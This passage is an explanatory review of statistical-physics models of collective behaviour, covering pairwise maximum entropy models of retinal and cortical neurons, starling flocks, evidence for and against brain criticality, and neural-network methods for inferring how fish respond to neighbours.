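The bias of each neuron comes out at −0.71. From the bias and the coupling, the model gives the chance that neuron 1 fires, given what neuron 2 is doing:

P(neuron 1 fires) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(h + Jσ₂)))

This is 50 per cent when neuron 2 fires and 5.6 per cent when it is silent. The formula relates one neuron's behaviour to the other's, as an interaction rule would, but the two neurons may not interact. The percentages would be the same if a third cell drove both and neither affected the other.

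The pairwise model can be tested only on three or more neurons, because with two the measurements used to fit it already determine the probability of every pattern. Suppose two neurons each fire at random in half of the bins, and a third fires whenever exactly one of them does. Every pair looks independent, so the pairwise model gives all eight patterns the same probability, although only four occur.

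### Ten cells at a time in the salamander retina

In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), Schneidman, Berry and colleagues tested the method on real neurons. They showed films of natural scenes to an isolated salamander retina and recorded 40 of its ganglion cells, which send the eye's output to the brain. Most pairs were only weakly correlated, with 90 per cent of the correlations between −0.02 and 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

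Treating such cells as independent gives badly wrong predictions for the whole group. Ten of the 40 cells fired in the same time bin several times a minute, which independent cells would do only once every three weeks.

The team then fitted the pairwise model to 250 groups of ten cells. Each fit used 55 measurements (ten firing rates and 45 correlations) to predict the probabilities of 1,024 patterns. To score the model, they calculated how much lower each group's entropy was than it would be if the cells were independent. This difference, the multi-information, includes correlations among three or more cells as well as pairs. In the two-neuron example, it is 0.94 − 0.85 = 0.09 bits. The pairwise model captured about 90 per cent of the multi-information in the salamander cells. It did about as well in guinea pig retina and captured over 95 per cent in cortical neurons grown in a dish.

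Schneidman and colleagues tested whether the cells were simply responding to the same film. They used a model in which each cell had its own firing rate at every moment of the film and otherwise fired independently. This model had about 10,000 parameters but did worse than the pairwise model in 232 of the 250 groups.

Weak correlations can have a large combined effect because almost every cell is slightly coupled to every other. The multi-information grew roughly with the square of the number of cells, while the entropy of independent cells grows only in proportion to the number of cells. If both trends continued, the two quantities would be equal at about 200 cells, and the network would freeze into a single pattern. Schneidman and colleagues knew that this does not literally happen, but predicted that groups of about 200 cells would be very strongly ordered. They suggested that an observer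 could then work out what some cells were doing from the activity of the rest.

### One number from a flock of starlings

In *Statistical mechanics for natural flocks of birds*, Bialek, Cavagna and colleagues (2011) applied the method to 21 flocks of between 122 and 4,268 starlings. They defined a bird's state as its heading in three dimensions. Because birds keep changing neighbours, fitting a coupling for each pair made no sense. The team instead assumed that every bird aligns equally strongly with its n nearest neighbours, which left only n and the alignment strength J to find.

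For each n, they set J to reproduce a single measurement, the average similarity between the headings of near neighbours. They then chose the n that made the observed headings most probable. In one snapshot of 1,246 birds, this n was 11, and the average over all flocks was about 21. The fitted model correctly predicted how similar two birds' headings were at any distance across the flock, and even the small correlations among sets of four birds. The best n did not depend on how tightly packed a flock was. This suggests that starlings respond to a fixed number of neighbours, unlike Vicsek's particles, which respond to all neighbours within a fixed radius.

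To check whether n was the actual number of neighbours each bird aligns with, Bialek and colleagues ran a planted-rule test, in which a method is tried on a simulation whose true rule is known. They simulated 512 birds, each aligning with a chosen number of neighbours, and the method overestimated that number about threefold. Correcting for this lowers the estimate for real starlings to about 7.8, close to the 7.0 that other researchers had found by a different method.

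The team attributes this to birds moving and carrying information to new neighbours, while the model treats the flock as a fixed network. But *Short-range interaction vs long-range correlation in bird flocks* (2014) reports that neighbours in natural flocks change slowly enough for fixed and moving models to give very similar results. If so, real flocks may not need as large a correction as the simulated one.

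The fit does not show that starlings align with each other. A model fitted only to the headings of Das and colleagues' flocking spheres would also give a positive J, even though those spheres turn away from each other.

### Do small groups predict large ones?

Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, argued that a pairwise model's success with ten neurons is almost no evidence that it will work for large networks. In a small group whose members rarely fire, three neurons hardly ever fire in the same time bin, so a model that gets the pairs right will be close to accurate overall. If each neuron fires independently in 1 per cent of bins, three or more out of ten fire together in about 0.01 per cent of bins. With 100 neurons, this happens in about 8 per cent of bins, and a model's mistakes about triplets start to matter.

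Roudi and colleagues measured the pairwise model's error as a fraction of the error from assuming independence. In small groups this fraction grows in proportion to N − 2, whatever the true distribution is, so good results there were more or less guaranteed. To learn about large networks, researchers need groups well above a crossover size:

N_c = 1 / (average probability that a neuron fires in a bin)

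In the example, N_c is 100. Schneidman and colleagues' groups were only about 0.35 times the crossover size. Shorter bins make the model look better because each bin then contains fewer spikes, but they also make neighbouring bins more alike, which the model does not account for.

The forecast for 200 cells also relied on an extrapolated curve in which entropy peaks at about 100 cells and then falls. This is impossible, because recording an extra neuron cannot reduce the uncertainty about the group.

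Larger recordings partly support the objection. In *Spin glass models for a network of real neurons* (2009), Tkačik, Schneidman and colleagues fitted all 40 cells and used the results to build synthetic networks of 120. These networks seemed to be near a critical point, the boundary between two kinds of collective behaviour. In their 2013 study, Tkačik and colleagues fitted groups of up to 120 real cells from a patch of retina containing about 200. Fitting 100 cells meant matching 5,050 measurements, so the model might have been fitting noise, but a model fitted to 90 per cent of the film's repeats predicted the remaining 10 per cent as well as it did those used for fitting.

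The pairwise model was accurate for ten cells. For 40, it began to misjudge how often many cells fire at once, and for 100, its estimate of how often all of them are silent was off by a factor of nearly three. These errors are real but far smaller than the independent model's. The researchers largely corrected them by also matching how often each possible number of cells fires at once. This adds only about 100 parameters and is equivalent to a second rule, in which each cell responds to the total activity of the group. An inhibitory neuron connected to all the others could have this effect.

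The pairwise model did better than Roudi and colleagues' argument might suggest, but pairwise interactions alone were not enough. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) found that pairwise models approximate random, strongly coupled networks surprisingly well. If this is true of networks in general, the model's success with the retina does not show that retinal cells interact in pairs.

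### Choosing the correlations that matter

Modern recordings can include 10,000 neurons, which form about 50 million pairs. In *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons*, Di Carlo, Mignacco and colleagues (2025) point out that recordings have not become correspondingly longer, so they do not contain enough data to estimate every correlation reliably. A model that matched the full distribution of activity along selected combinations of neurons worked well on more than 1,000 cells in the mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. It worked much better than a model that matched only the average and variance of the population's total activity, which tended to jump between a low-activity and a high-activity state, unlike real networks.

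Another approach still uses pairwise correlations, but only the most informative ones. In *Minimax entropy*, Carcamo, Weaver and colleagues (2025) explain how to choose them. Their method fits a maximum entropy model to each candidate set of correlations, as before, and keeps the model with the lowest entropy. Each model's entropy exceeds that of the real system by exactly the information the model misses, so the model with the lowest entropy is the most accurate.

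They illustrate this with three units that have couplings of 3, −2 and 1 and no biases. With no measurements, all eight patterns are equally likely and the entropy is 3 bits. Working through their example gives these values:

| Correlations matched | Entropy of the model |
|---|---|
| None | 3 bits |
| Only the pair with coupling 1 | 2.57 bits |
| Only the pair with coupling −2 | 2.52 bits |
| Only the pair with coupling 3 | 2.12 bits |
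| The pairs with couplings 3 and −2 | 1.640 bits |
| All three (the true system) | 1.637 bits |

The third correlation adds almost nothing, because the other two nearly determine it.

With thousands of neurons, there are too many possible sets of pairs to compare them all. *Exact minimax entropy models of large-scale neuronal activity* (2024) shows that a computer can find the best set exactly if the pairs must form a tree, a network without loops. In the mouse hippocampus, the best tree used 0.1 per cent of the correlations, captured 50 times as much information as a random tree and produced realistic synchrony. *Exactly solvable statistical physics models for large neuronal populations* (2023) found no sign that the information captured by such trees was levelling off at around 1,000 neurons.

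Brains are full of loops, however. Carcamo and Lynn (2024), in *Statistical physics of large-scale neural activity with loops*, allowed some loops in their model. They added neurons one at a time and connected each to two already in the network, choosing the connections that lowered the entropy most. They applied this method to 45 recordings of about 10,000 neurons each from the visual systems of seven mice. The chosen networks contained about 0.04 per cent of all correlations and reduced the uncertainty about the neurons' activity by 10.9 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for random networks of the same kind.

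Connecting each neuron to those physically closest to it captured less than a fifth as much information, so some important correlations must link distant cells. In a test on simulated networks of up to 10,000 neurons, the program found over 75 per cent of the interactions built into the simulation.

Carcamo and Lynn also compared 13 populations while the mice watched images or moving stripes and while they faced a blank screen. The two networks for each population shared 12 per cent of their connections, and 70 to 85 per cent when only the strongest were counted. About 0.04 per cent would be expected by chance. They take this overlap as a hint that real interactions between neurons underlie the strongest correlations. The visual stimuli are unlikely to have created these correlations, but shared input from elsewhere in the brain could have, since it could persist when the screen goes blank.

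### How much can other neurons explain?

Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, asked how well one can predict a single neuron from the others. The model treats that neuron as an artificial neuron whose inputs are the activity of the others and whose output is a probability of firing:

P(y = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ)))

Here y is the neuron being modelled, xᵢ is 1 if input neuron i is active and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is that input's weight, and b is a bias. This is the maximum entropy model that matches the neuron's correlation with each input separately. It cannot represent a neuron that responds only when exactly one of two inputs is active, like the third cell in the earlier example.

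Lynn's program chose inputs one at a time, always adding the one that most reduced the uncertainty about the neuron. It stopped once the model could predict the neuron's correlations with all the others to within experimental error. Tests on data left out of the fit suggested that this avoided fitting noise. The results for a typical neuron were:

| Recording | Neurons recorded | Inputs needed | Variability explained |
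|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse hippocampus | 1,485 | 214 | Over 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex, natural images | 11,445 | 108 | 91% |
| Brain of the worm *C. elegans* | 128 | 5 | 62% |
| Salamander retina | 160 | 100 | About 30% |

In the hippocampus, the models also predicted, to within experimental error, 99.85 per cent of the tested correlations among three neurons, which had not been used to fit them. Models with the same number of randomly chosen inputs did far worse. These results are good evidence that, in these recordings, a neuron's activity rarely depends on special combinations of the others.

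The retina is an important exception. Lynn attributes its low figure to ganglion cells getting most of their information from light-sensitive cells that the electrodes did not record. That is plausible, but the recording method may also explain the difference. The retinal electrodes registered individual spikes, while the other three recordings tracked calcium, which rises and falls with a cell's electrical activity. In the visual cortex, the microscope took a reading only every two-thirds of a second. Large recordings of spikes from a compact region of the brain would help to separate the two explanations.

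The 91 per cent figure for visual cortex is compatible with Carcamo and Lynn's 10.9 per cent because the two measure different things. If two neurons always fire together, each explains 100 per cent of the other's activity, but knowing that they match reduces the uncertainty about the pair by only half. Lynn also used many more correlations per neuron.

### A coupling is not a synapse

A coupling is more informative than a raw correlation. In one of the salamander groups, cells A and B were clearly correlated, but their coupling was close to zero (−0.02). Their strong couplings to a third cell, C, accounted for the correlation. Tkačik and colleagues' 2009 paper points out that in a densely connected network, most of the correlation between two neurons comes through indirect paths like the one through C.

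The model can remove indirect paths only if they run through recorded cells. For example, suppose three cells have no biases, and A and B are each coupled to C with strength 0.6 but not to each other. If the electrodes miss C, the fitted coupling between A and B becomes 0.30. A shared stimulus can also produce a fitted coupling between unconnected cells. Couplings in the Ising model, like Hopfield's connections, are equally strong in both directions, unlike most synapses.

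Lynn's weights resemble synapses in several ways. They can differ between the two directions connecting a pair of neurons, most possible connections are absent, a few are very strong, and positive and negative weights are about equally common. When Lynn simulated an Ising network, the method recovered the true interactions, but Lynn warns that weights fitted to real recordings may reflect unrecorded neurons or chemical signals that bypass synapses. Comparing the weights with a map of the same animal's synapses would be a stronger test than a general resemblance.

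A fitted model also does not necessarily predict what will happen when someone interferes with the network. Lynn ablated inputs to neurons in the fitted models and found that neurons could lose nearly 90 per cent of their inputs with little loss of information. But this ablation was a calculation that treated some neurons' activity as unknown, using data from an intact brain. Silencing the same cells in a living animal could change how all the others behave.

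## Whether brains sit near a critical point

The synthetic networks that Tkačik and colleagues built from retinal recordings seemed to lie near a critical point. According to the criticality hypothesis, healthy brains do too, operating close to the boundary between a quiet state, in which activity soon dies out, and a runaway state, in which it spreads almost everywhere. Most of the evidence is a statistical pattern in the sizes of bursts of brain activity. Models at a critical point produce this pattern, so supporters infer that brains are near one. Critics reply that other mechanisms produce it too.

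### Sandpiles and branching processes

In the sandpile model, toppling squares pass grains to their neighbours, and grains leave the pile only at its edges. When the pile is low, most avalanches are small, little sand reaches the edges, and the pile grows. When it is heavily loaded, large avalanches carry sand away. The pile therefore settles between these two conditions without anyone tuning it, which physicists call self-organised criticality. This works only if grains arrive slowly enough for each avalanche to finish before the next grain falls. Mora and Bialek point out in *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010) that real sand behaves very differently from the model.

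A branching process is simpler because it has no grid. Each active unit activates a random number of others, and the average of that number is the branching parameter, σ. One unit activates σ others on average, and those activate σ² more, so for σ below 1 the average size of an avalanche is:

1 + σ + σ² + … = 1/(1 − σ)

If each active unit triggers σ others on average, the average avalanche size is 10 for σ = 0.9 and 100 for σ = 0.99. At the critical value of σ = 1, every avalanche eventually dies out, but huge ones are common enough to make the average size infinite. If σ is above 1, some avalanches in an unlimited population never end.

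Suppose that each active unit activates either two others or none, with equal probability. Half of all avalanches then consist of a single unit, one in eight has three units, and one in sixteen has five. For large sizes s, the probabilities approach a power law:

P(s) ∝ s^(−3/2)

An avalanche of size 100 is about 32 times as rare as one of size 10, and one of size 10,000 is about 32 times as rare as one of size 1,000. Because the ratio is the same at every scale, physicists call the pattern scale-invariant. By contrast, an exponential distribution that made size 10 about 32 times as rare as size 1 would make size 100 about 10¹⁵ times as rare as size 10. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law appears as a straight line whose slope is the exponent, here −3/2.

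### Avalanches in rat cortex

In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz looked for this pattern in slices of rat cortex grown on grids of 60 electrodes, spaced 0.2 millimetres apart. They recorded seven cultures for a total of 70 hours. Each electrode picked up the combined voltage of many nearby cells, and they counted each sharp dip as an event. They divided the recordings into bins a few milliseconds long and defined an avalanche as a run of consecutive bins containing events, with an empty bin before and after it. Its size was the number of electrodes that recorded events during the run.

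The avalanche sizes followed a power law with an exponent near −3/2. The power law broke off near 60, the number of electrodes, and earlier when the researchers analysed only 30 or 15 of them. This suggests that the size of the array, rather than the tissue, limited the largest avalanche they could see. One active electrode also led, on average, to about one active electrode in the next time bin. Both the exponent and this average match a critical branching process.

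The exponent depends on the bin width, because short bins cut a long avalanche into pieces and long bins merge separate ones. It changed as Beggs and Plenz varied the bin from 1 to 16 milliseconds, so they matched the bin to the average gap between events on the array.

They also used simulations to explore why a brain might benefit from σ = 1. They fed patterns into small layered networks and measured how much information about the input reached the last layer. The networks transmitted the most information when σ was close to 1. Signals tended to die out on the way when σ was well below 1, and when it was well above 1, so many units became active that different inputs were hard to tell apart.

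### The case for criticality

Researchers have since found similar avalanches in anaesthetised rats and cats, and in awake monkeys, mice and humans, using methods ranging from electrodes to brain scans (*Repertoires of Spike Avalanches Are Modulated by Behavior and Novelty*). Klaus, Yu and Plenz (2011) found that a power law fitted avalanche sizes significantly better than three common alternatives, including an exponential (*Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches*).

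Drugs allow a more direct test, because tissue near a critical point should move away from it when a drug changes its excitability. Beggs reports in *A continuous phase transition in neocortical slice networks* that drugged slices departed systematically from the power law as a control parameter changed. A critical branching model reproduced this, but models of random activity did not.

Supporters also look at how the exponents for different properties of avalanches fit together. Let T be an avalanche's duration. Near a critical point, theory predicts three power laws:

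P(s) ∝ s^(−a)

P(T) ∝ T^(−b)

average size ∝ T^γ

It also predicts that their exponents satisfy

(b − 1)/(a − 1) = γ

In *Universal Critical Dynamics in High Resolution Neuronal Avalanche Data* (2012), Friedman, Ito and colleagues tested this on ten cultured slices of rat cortex. Their array had 512 electrodes only 60 micrometres apart, which let them detect the spikes of 100 to 340 individual neurons per slice. In one slice, a was 1.7 and b was 1.9, which predicts a γ of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, matching the measured value of 1.3.

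Friedman and colleagues then compared the average time course of activity in short and long avalanches. With a γ of 1.3, an avalanche that lasts four times as long should reach a peak about 1.5 times as high (4^0.3) but otherwise have the same shape. In two slices, including the one with the matching exponents, the rescaled curves for different durations overlapped and were nearly parabolic. The other eight slices failed this test, and the researchers classified them as subcritical (too quiet) or supercritical (too active). The study shows that cortical tissue can behave as the theory predicts, but most of these samples did not.

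In *The scale-invariant, temporal profile of neuronal avalanches in relation to cortical γ–oscillations*, Miller, Yu and Plenz (2019) found parabolas in awake monkeys that matched with an exponent near 2. A simple branching process, with a = 1.5 and b = 2, has an exponent of 2. Friedman and colleagues got 2 from their simulation when every neuron was equally likely to trigger every other, and 1.3 when they used the connection probabilities estimated from each slice. Differences in wiring might explain the disagreement, although the two teams also recorded different signals.

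If brains benefit from criticality, they should return to it after a disturbance. A team at Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) tested this by depriving animals of vision in one eye. *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra, 2026) reports that the power laws in the visual cortex broke down and then recovered over about a day. Keith Hengen, a neuroscientist on the team, conceded in WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019) that simple power laws "can pop out of random noise". He called the relation between exponents "the only true signature of criticality". By 2025, in WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*, he was describing criticality as "the optimal computational state of the brain".

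In *Hierarchical organization of critical brain dynamics*, Cambrainha, Castro and colleagues (2026) repeatedly merged the activity of neurons in mouse visual cortex and hippocampus into coarser summaries. The distribution of these summaries approaches a bell curve if the neurons are independent, but not if the system is at a critical point. The recordings stayed further from a bell curve than shuffled data did, and the visual areas deviated most while the mice performed a task.

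By this measure, areas that receive visual information early seem closest to criticality. But areas that receive it later seem closest when measured by how much longer activity persists in larger groups of neurons. If both measures tracked distance from the same critical point, they should rank the areas in the same order.

Simões, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Allometric scaling of brain activity explained by avalanche criticality*, argue that criticality explains why neurons fire less often in larger brains. They cite one study in which excitatory cortical neurons fired at an average of about 4.3 spikes per second in resting rats and 1.15 in humans. In their simulations of critical networks, total firing grew as N^0.37 or N^0.46, where N is the number of neurons. Estimates for real brains are much higher, at N^0.76 across rodents and N^0.86 across primates, so the simulations get the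 direction of the effect right but exaggerate its size. The matching direction is weak evidence for criticality, because Simões, Lombardi and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality*, found that total firing also grew more slowly than N in a similar network tuned away from the critical point.

### Power laws without a critical point

A mixture of ordinary distributions can produce a power law even when the neurons are not near a critical point. Suppose avalanche sizes in some tissue always follow an exponential distribution, but their average changes as the tissue's excitability drifts. If the reciprocal of the average is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the combined record follows a power law for large sizes, with an exponent of −2.

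The relation between exponents is a weaker test than Hengen suggested, since it follows from the three power laws themselves. The chance that an avalanche lasts longer than T falls as T^(−(b − 1)), and the chance that it is larger than s falls as s^(−(a − 1)). If avalanches of duration T reliably have a size near T^γ, these are the same avalanches, and the two chances must fall together:

b − 1 = γ(a − 1)

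Friedman and colleagues tested this relation, but its derivation does not involve a critical point. Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe, two prominent critics of the hypothesis, showed in 2017 that the relation also holds in non-critical systems. Sipling and colleagues conclude that it tests only for scale invariance, which a critical system must have but other systems can have too. They apply the same reasoning to rescaled curves, although matching a whole curve is harder than matching one number.

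The exponent of −3/2 is also less certain than it first appeared. Several later experiments and simulations produced other exponents, which often changed with the bin width and the threshold for counting an event.

Sipling and colleagues also question the argument from information processing. They think the studies behind it show that networks perform well when they have power-law correlations, whatever causes the correlations. They add that a brain may not need to perform as well as possible and might do better to save energy once it performs well enough.

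### Slow resources as an alternative

Sipling and colleagues propose a different mechanism, which they call memory-induced long-range order. Neurons need resources to fire, such as ATP (the molecule that supplies cells with energy) and vesicles (small packets of the chemicals that carry signals across synapses). Spiking depletes these resources, and they recover slowly. In general form, the model is:

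dρ/dt = F(ρ, R)

dR/dt = (1/τ) G(ρ, R)

ρ is the level of activity in a patch of tissue, R is its supply of resources, and F and G describe how each depends on both. The number τ is large, so R changes much more slowly than ρ. A low R means that the patch was active recently, and this record of past activity is what the researchers mean by memory. Through it, earlier avalanches influence where later ones can spread, and distant patches become correlated.

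In a simulated sheet of tissue, avalanche sizes followed power laws for values of τ from about 25 to 82. Below that range there was little activity, and above it activity never stopped. Sipling and colleagues take this to mean that power laws occur throughout a phase, a broad region of conditions, so a brain would not need to be at one exact point. But the top of the range is only about three times the bottom, and small simulations also make a critical point look wider than it is. Larger simulations could test whether the range narrows.

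They suggest an experiment to distinguish the two accounts. Researchers would grow neurons on an electrode array, measure how quickly vesicles recycle, and gradually add 2-deoxyglucose, which slows ATP production and should therefore increase τ. If the tissue is at a critical point, the change should move it away from that point, and an exponential distribution should quickly replace the power law. If the tissue is in a broad phase, the power law should persist across a range of doses.

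The result might be hard to interpret. An energy shortage could change how excitable the neurons are, which could disrupt avalanches under either account. A surviving power law would also be ambiguous if the tissue had time to readjust to a critical point. The earlier vision experiment is similarly ambiguous, because Sipling and colleagues say the day-long recovery could also reflect slow variables returning to normal.

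Beggs replied to Touboul and Destexhe in 2022, before this proposal appeared. According to Sipling and colleagues, he argued that signs of criticality in a brain must come from collective behaviour, involve correlations over long times and support information processing, and that Touboul and Destexhe's counterexamples lack these three features. The resource model clearly has the first two. For the third, Sipling and colleagues cite computing methods based on a similar kind of memory, which have beaten leading algorithms on several hard problems. These results make it plausible that such a system can process information well, but they are not evidence that cortex does so in this way.

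### Why fitted models look critical

A separate argument for criticality comes from maximum entropy models, which match chosen measurements and are otherwise as random as possible. Mora and Bialek reviewed models fitted to neurons, proteins and flocks and found that all appeared to sit at critical points. They suggested that some deeper principle might be responsible.

To check how close a fitted model is to a critical point, researchers divide all its biases and couplings by a temperature parameter, T, which equals 1 for the fitted model. They then look for the value of T at which the model's energy fluctuates most, because these fluctuations peak near a critical point. If the peak is close to T = 1, they describe the model as nearly critical. T is not the physical temperature of the tissue, so the test concerns the model.

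Mastromatteo and Marsili (2011), in *On the criticality of inferred models*, argued that fitting a model to data can itself place the model near a critical point. A slight change in a model's couplings greatly changes the data it generates near a critical point, but even a large change has little effect far from one. Most models that can be told apart by the data they generate therefore lie near critical points.

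A model fitted to data can be close to critical even when the system that produced the data is not. One planted-rule test used 100 simulated units, in which each event briefly raised the chance of further events in all the units. This process has no true phase transition, but a magnet model fitted to its output was close to critical when the time bins were long enough to show correlations and short enough to keep most events separate.

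Carcamo and Lynn (2026) built on this argument in *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons*, using 146 recordings from mice, each of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 neurons. One hundred of the recordings used electrodes in the visual cortex and thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain), 45 tracked calcium in the visual cortex, and one tracked calcium in the hippocampus.

Carcamo and Lynn reduced every recording to two numbers. The mean activity, m, is the average state of the neurons, with +1 for active and −1 for silent. The correlation strength, χ, is N times the variance of the group's average state from moment to moment. The maximum entropy model that matches both is the Curie-Weiss model, a magnet in which every spin influences every other equally:

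P(x) = (1/Z) exp[h Σᵢ xᵢ + (λ/2N)(Σᵢ xᵢ)²]

Here xᵢ is the state of neuron i, and Z has the same role as in the pairwise model. The field h pushes all the neurons towards activity if it is positive and towards silence if it is negative. The coupling λ sets how strongly the neurons tend to be in the same state. For very large groups, the model is critical only when h = 0 and λ is at least 1. If λ is above 1, moving h from just below 0 to just above it makes the group jump from mostly silent to mostly active.

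All 146 fitted models had h close to 0 and λ of at least about 1, although the correlation strengths in the recordings differed by a factor of nearly 100. Carcamo and Lynn give an approximation that explains why:

m₀ = √(m² + χ/N)

h = tanh⁻¹(m/m₀) / (N m₀)

λ = tanh⁻¹(m₀) / m₀

Take a mean activity of −0.9, which means that neurons are active in 5 per cent of time bins, and a correlation strength of 10. The formulas give:

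| | 1,000 neurons | 10,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| m₀ | 0.9055 | 0.9006 |
| Coupling λ | 1.66 | 1.64 |
| Field h | −0.0032 | −0.00045 |

The measurements are the same in both columns, but with ten times as many neurons the field h is about seven times closer to its critical value of 0. Because h acts on every neuron, a weaker field is enough to keep a larger group mostly silent. Near the critical line, a tiny change in h produces a large change in activity, so fitting h to very different recordings gives almost the same value.

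When Carcamo and Lynn shuffled each neuron's activity in time, which removes real correlations, the fitted coupling moved towards 0, so the method does not place every dataset near the critical point. But very weak correlations are enough to place one there. For a mean activity of −0.9, independent neurons have a χ of at most 0.19, and in very large groups no model off the critical line can have a χ above about 0.28. In a group of 1,000 equally active neurons, this upper limit corresponds to an average correlation between pairs of less than 0.001. All 146 recordings exceeded the limit for their mean activity.

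### From a critical fit to the tissue

In the worked example's approximation, the group switches between an average state of −m₀ and one of +m₀. With 1,000 neurons, it spends about 99.7 per cent of the time in the first state, where about 5 per cent of neurons are active, and 0.3 per cent in the second, where about 95 per cent are active. Di Carlo and colleagues had already found that a model matching only these two measurements makes such jumps, while real networks do not. The critical boundary in the model therefore seems to separate normal activity from a state that the tissue never enters.

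The fitted models also lie near the wrong kind of boundary for the avalanche argument. Theirs is an abrupt transition, whereas the criticality hypothesis usually concerns a continuous one, like that at σ = 1 in a branching process. Carcamo and Lynn accept that their model misses many features of neural activity, but expect richer models to lie near critical points for the same reason. They also say that a brain can show signs of criticality without being critical. Their result shows only that one should expect a nearly critical fit from a large, correlated recording, not that brains are far from a critical point.

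Leaving out unobserved variables can also make a fitted model look critical, as in work described in the review *Colloquium* (2017).

Simões, Lombardi and colleagues tested what a richer model can show about tissue whose condition is already known. They used 15 recordings of rat cortex cultures, each with 60 electrodes, which an earlier study had classified by their avalanches. Five untreated cultures were critical, five were supercritical after a drug weakened inhibition, and five were subcritical after drugs weakened excitation. The fitted models matched each electrode's activity, the correlations between pairs of electrodes, and how often any given number of electrodes were active together.

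Models of the untreated cultures showed the expected peak near T = 1, but models of the supercritical cultures showed an equally strong one. Models of the four cultures given two drugs that reduce excitation showed no clear peak. The fifth culture, given only one, looked critical in the model even though its avalanches were subcritical.

A critical fit is some evidence that activity is strongly collective, because it helped distinguish the quietest cultures from the rest. But it could not distinguish the untreated cultures from the overexcited ones, which respond to a much narrower range of stimuli. The models ignore how activity spreads from one time bin to the next, and the drug that reduces inhibition strongly alters this spread. Simões and colleagues suggest that models that include this timing may do better.

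## Searching for rules with machine learning

A maximum entropy model has a fixed formula, so fitting it to a recording only sets its parameters. Machine learning can also search for the form of the rule. A large neural network can represent almost any rule and usually predicts well, but the rule cannot be read directly from its thousands or millions of weights. A short equation is easy to read but may miss much of what an animal or a neuron does.

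Daniels (2021), in *Inferring the Logic of Collective Information Processors*, recommends first inferring the most accurate model possible, however complicated, and then simplifying it. How easily a model can be simplified depends more on how many inputs it has than on how many weights. Researchers can plot a network with two inputs as a map even if it has 50,000 weights, but they can't picture one with 150 inputs.

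Because these methods can produce almost any rule, including a wrong one, researchers check them with planted-rule tests like the one Bialek and colleagues ran on simulated birds.

### Force maps

A force map shows how an animal changes its speed and direction, on average, when a neighbour is in a given position. To make one for fish, researchers take the tracks of a group and place one fish, the focal fish, at the centre of a grid, facing forwards. For each square, they average how the focal fish speeds up, slows down or turns when a neighbour is there. Katz and colleagues made such maps for golden shiners in 2011. They fitted one force along the fish's path and one across it, without assuming separate rules for repulsion, alignment and attraction, as Mudaliar and Schaerf (2023) explain in *An examination of force maps targeted at orientation interactions in moving groups*.

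Another team mapped how mosquitofish respond to their neighbours in the same year. According to *On the duality between interaction responses and mutual positions*, both species sped up to catch neighbours in front and slowed down for those behind, and did the reverse when a neighbour was too close. Both showed only weak alignment responses. The fish ended up facing the same way mostly because they followed each other, so a model with a strong alignment rule could have reproduced the schools while misrepresenting how the fish interact. Pigeons, by contrast, showed a strong and explicit alignment response.

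The main weakness of the averaging method is that a fish may respond to several neighbours at once. Suppose a fish ignores a neighbour one body length to its right but turns towards a neighbour two body lengths away on the same side. If both places always contain a fish, the map shows the same turn for both. If the fish had only one neighbour at a time, the map would show the correct response. The map can therefore change with group size even if the rule stays the same.

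In *Data-driven models of collective motion derived directly from force maps*, Schaerf (2025) says that force maps can capture the general form of interaction rules, but that variation in a group's size and overall movement pattern causes errors. He proposes simulating X-ray tetras using the maps themselves as the rules, and checking whether the simulated fish move like real ones.

Maps can also be hard to interpret. *Selective social interactions and speed-induced leadership in schooling fish* (2024) mapped interactions in a school of 39 black neon tetras. Attraction and repulsion looked much as they do in standard models, but half of the alignment map showed the opposite of alignment. Because the map is an average, it cannot show whether the fish follow such a rule.

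### Attention networks for zebrafish

In *Deep attention networks reveal the rules of collective motion in zebrafish* (2019), Heras, Romero-Ferrero and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a fish would turn left or right within one second. They used ten-minute videos of groups of 60, 80 or 100 young zebrafish. The inputs described the focal fish's movement and the positions and velocities of its 25 nearest neighbours.

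They first trained a network that was accurate but hard to interpret. For turns of between 20 and 160 degrees, it predicted the correct side 85.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a model that had information only about the focal fish. They then built a more readable network from two modules. One computes the evidence Πᵢ that neighbour i provides for a right turn, and the other computes how much weight Wᵢ that neighbour gets:

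z = Σᵢ ΠᵢWᵢ / Σⱼ Wⱼ

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose three neighbours provide evidence of 2, −1 and −1. With equal weights, z is 0 and the fish is equally likely to turn either way. With weights of 6, 1 and 1, z is 1.25 and the chance of a right turn is 78 per cent. Attention heads in a transformer weight tokens in a similar way.

This network's accuracy was between 85.1 and 85.3 per cent, so the readable structure reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Each module depends on only a few variables, so the researchers could plot what it had learned. The fish tended to align with a fast-moving neighbour seven body lengths to the side, but turned towards a slow one at the same position. Slow neighbours close by repelled the fish. The network gave more weight to neighbours that were close or moving fast, particularly those in front or to the side.

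The weights also give an estimate of how many neighbours a fish responds to. In the groups of 100, the average was 16.6 neighbours, including 4.8 that mattered most, and these numbers could change in less than a second. Unlike the birds in the starling model, these fish seem to select which neighbours to respond to from moment to moment.

Some of the network's accuracy does not come from interactions. As a control, Heras and colleagues shifted each fish's path in time, so that the focal fish could not have been responding to the neighbours in the data. A network trained on these shifted paths still reached 70.3 per cent, well above the 60 per cent for the focal fish alone, probably because the positions of other fish indicate where the walls are. Both the real and the shifted data produced an area of apparent anti-alignment five to seven body lengths behind the focal fish, which the researchers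 attribute to the walls.

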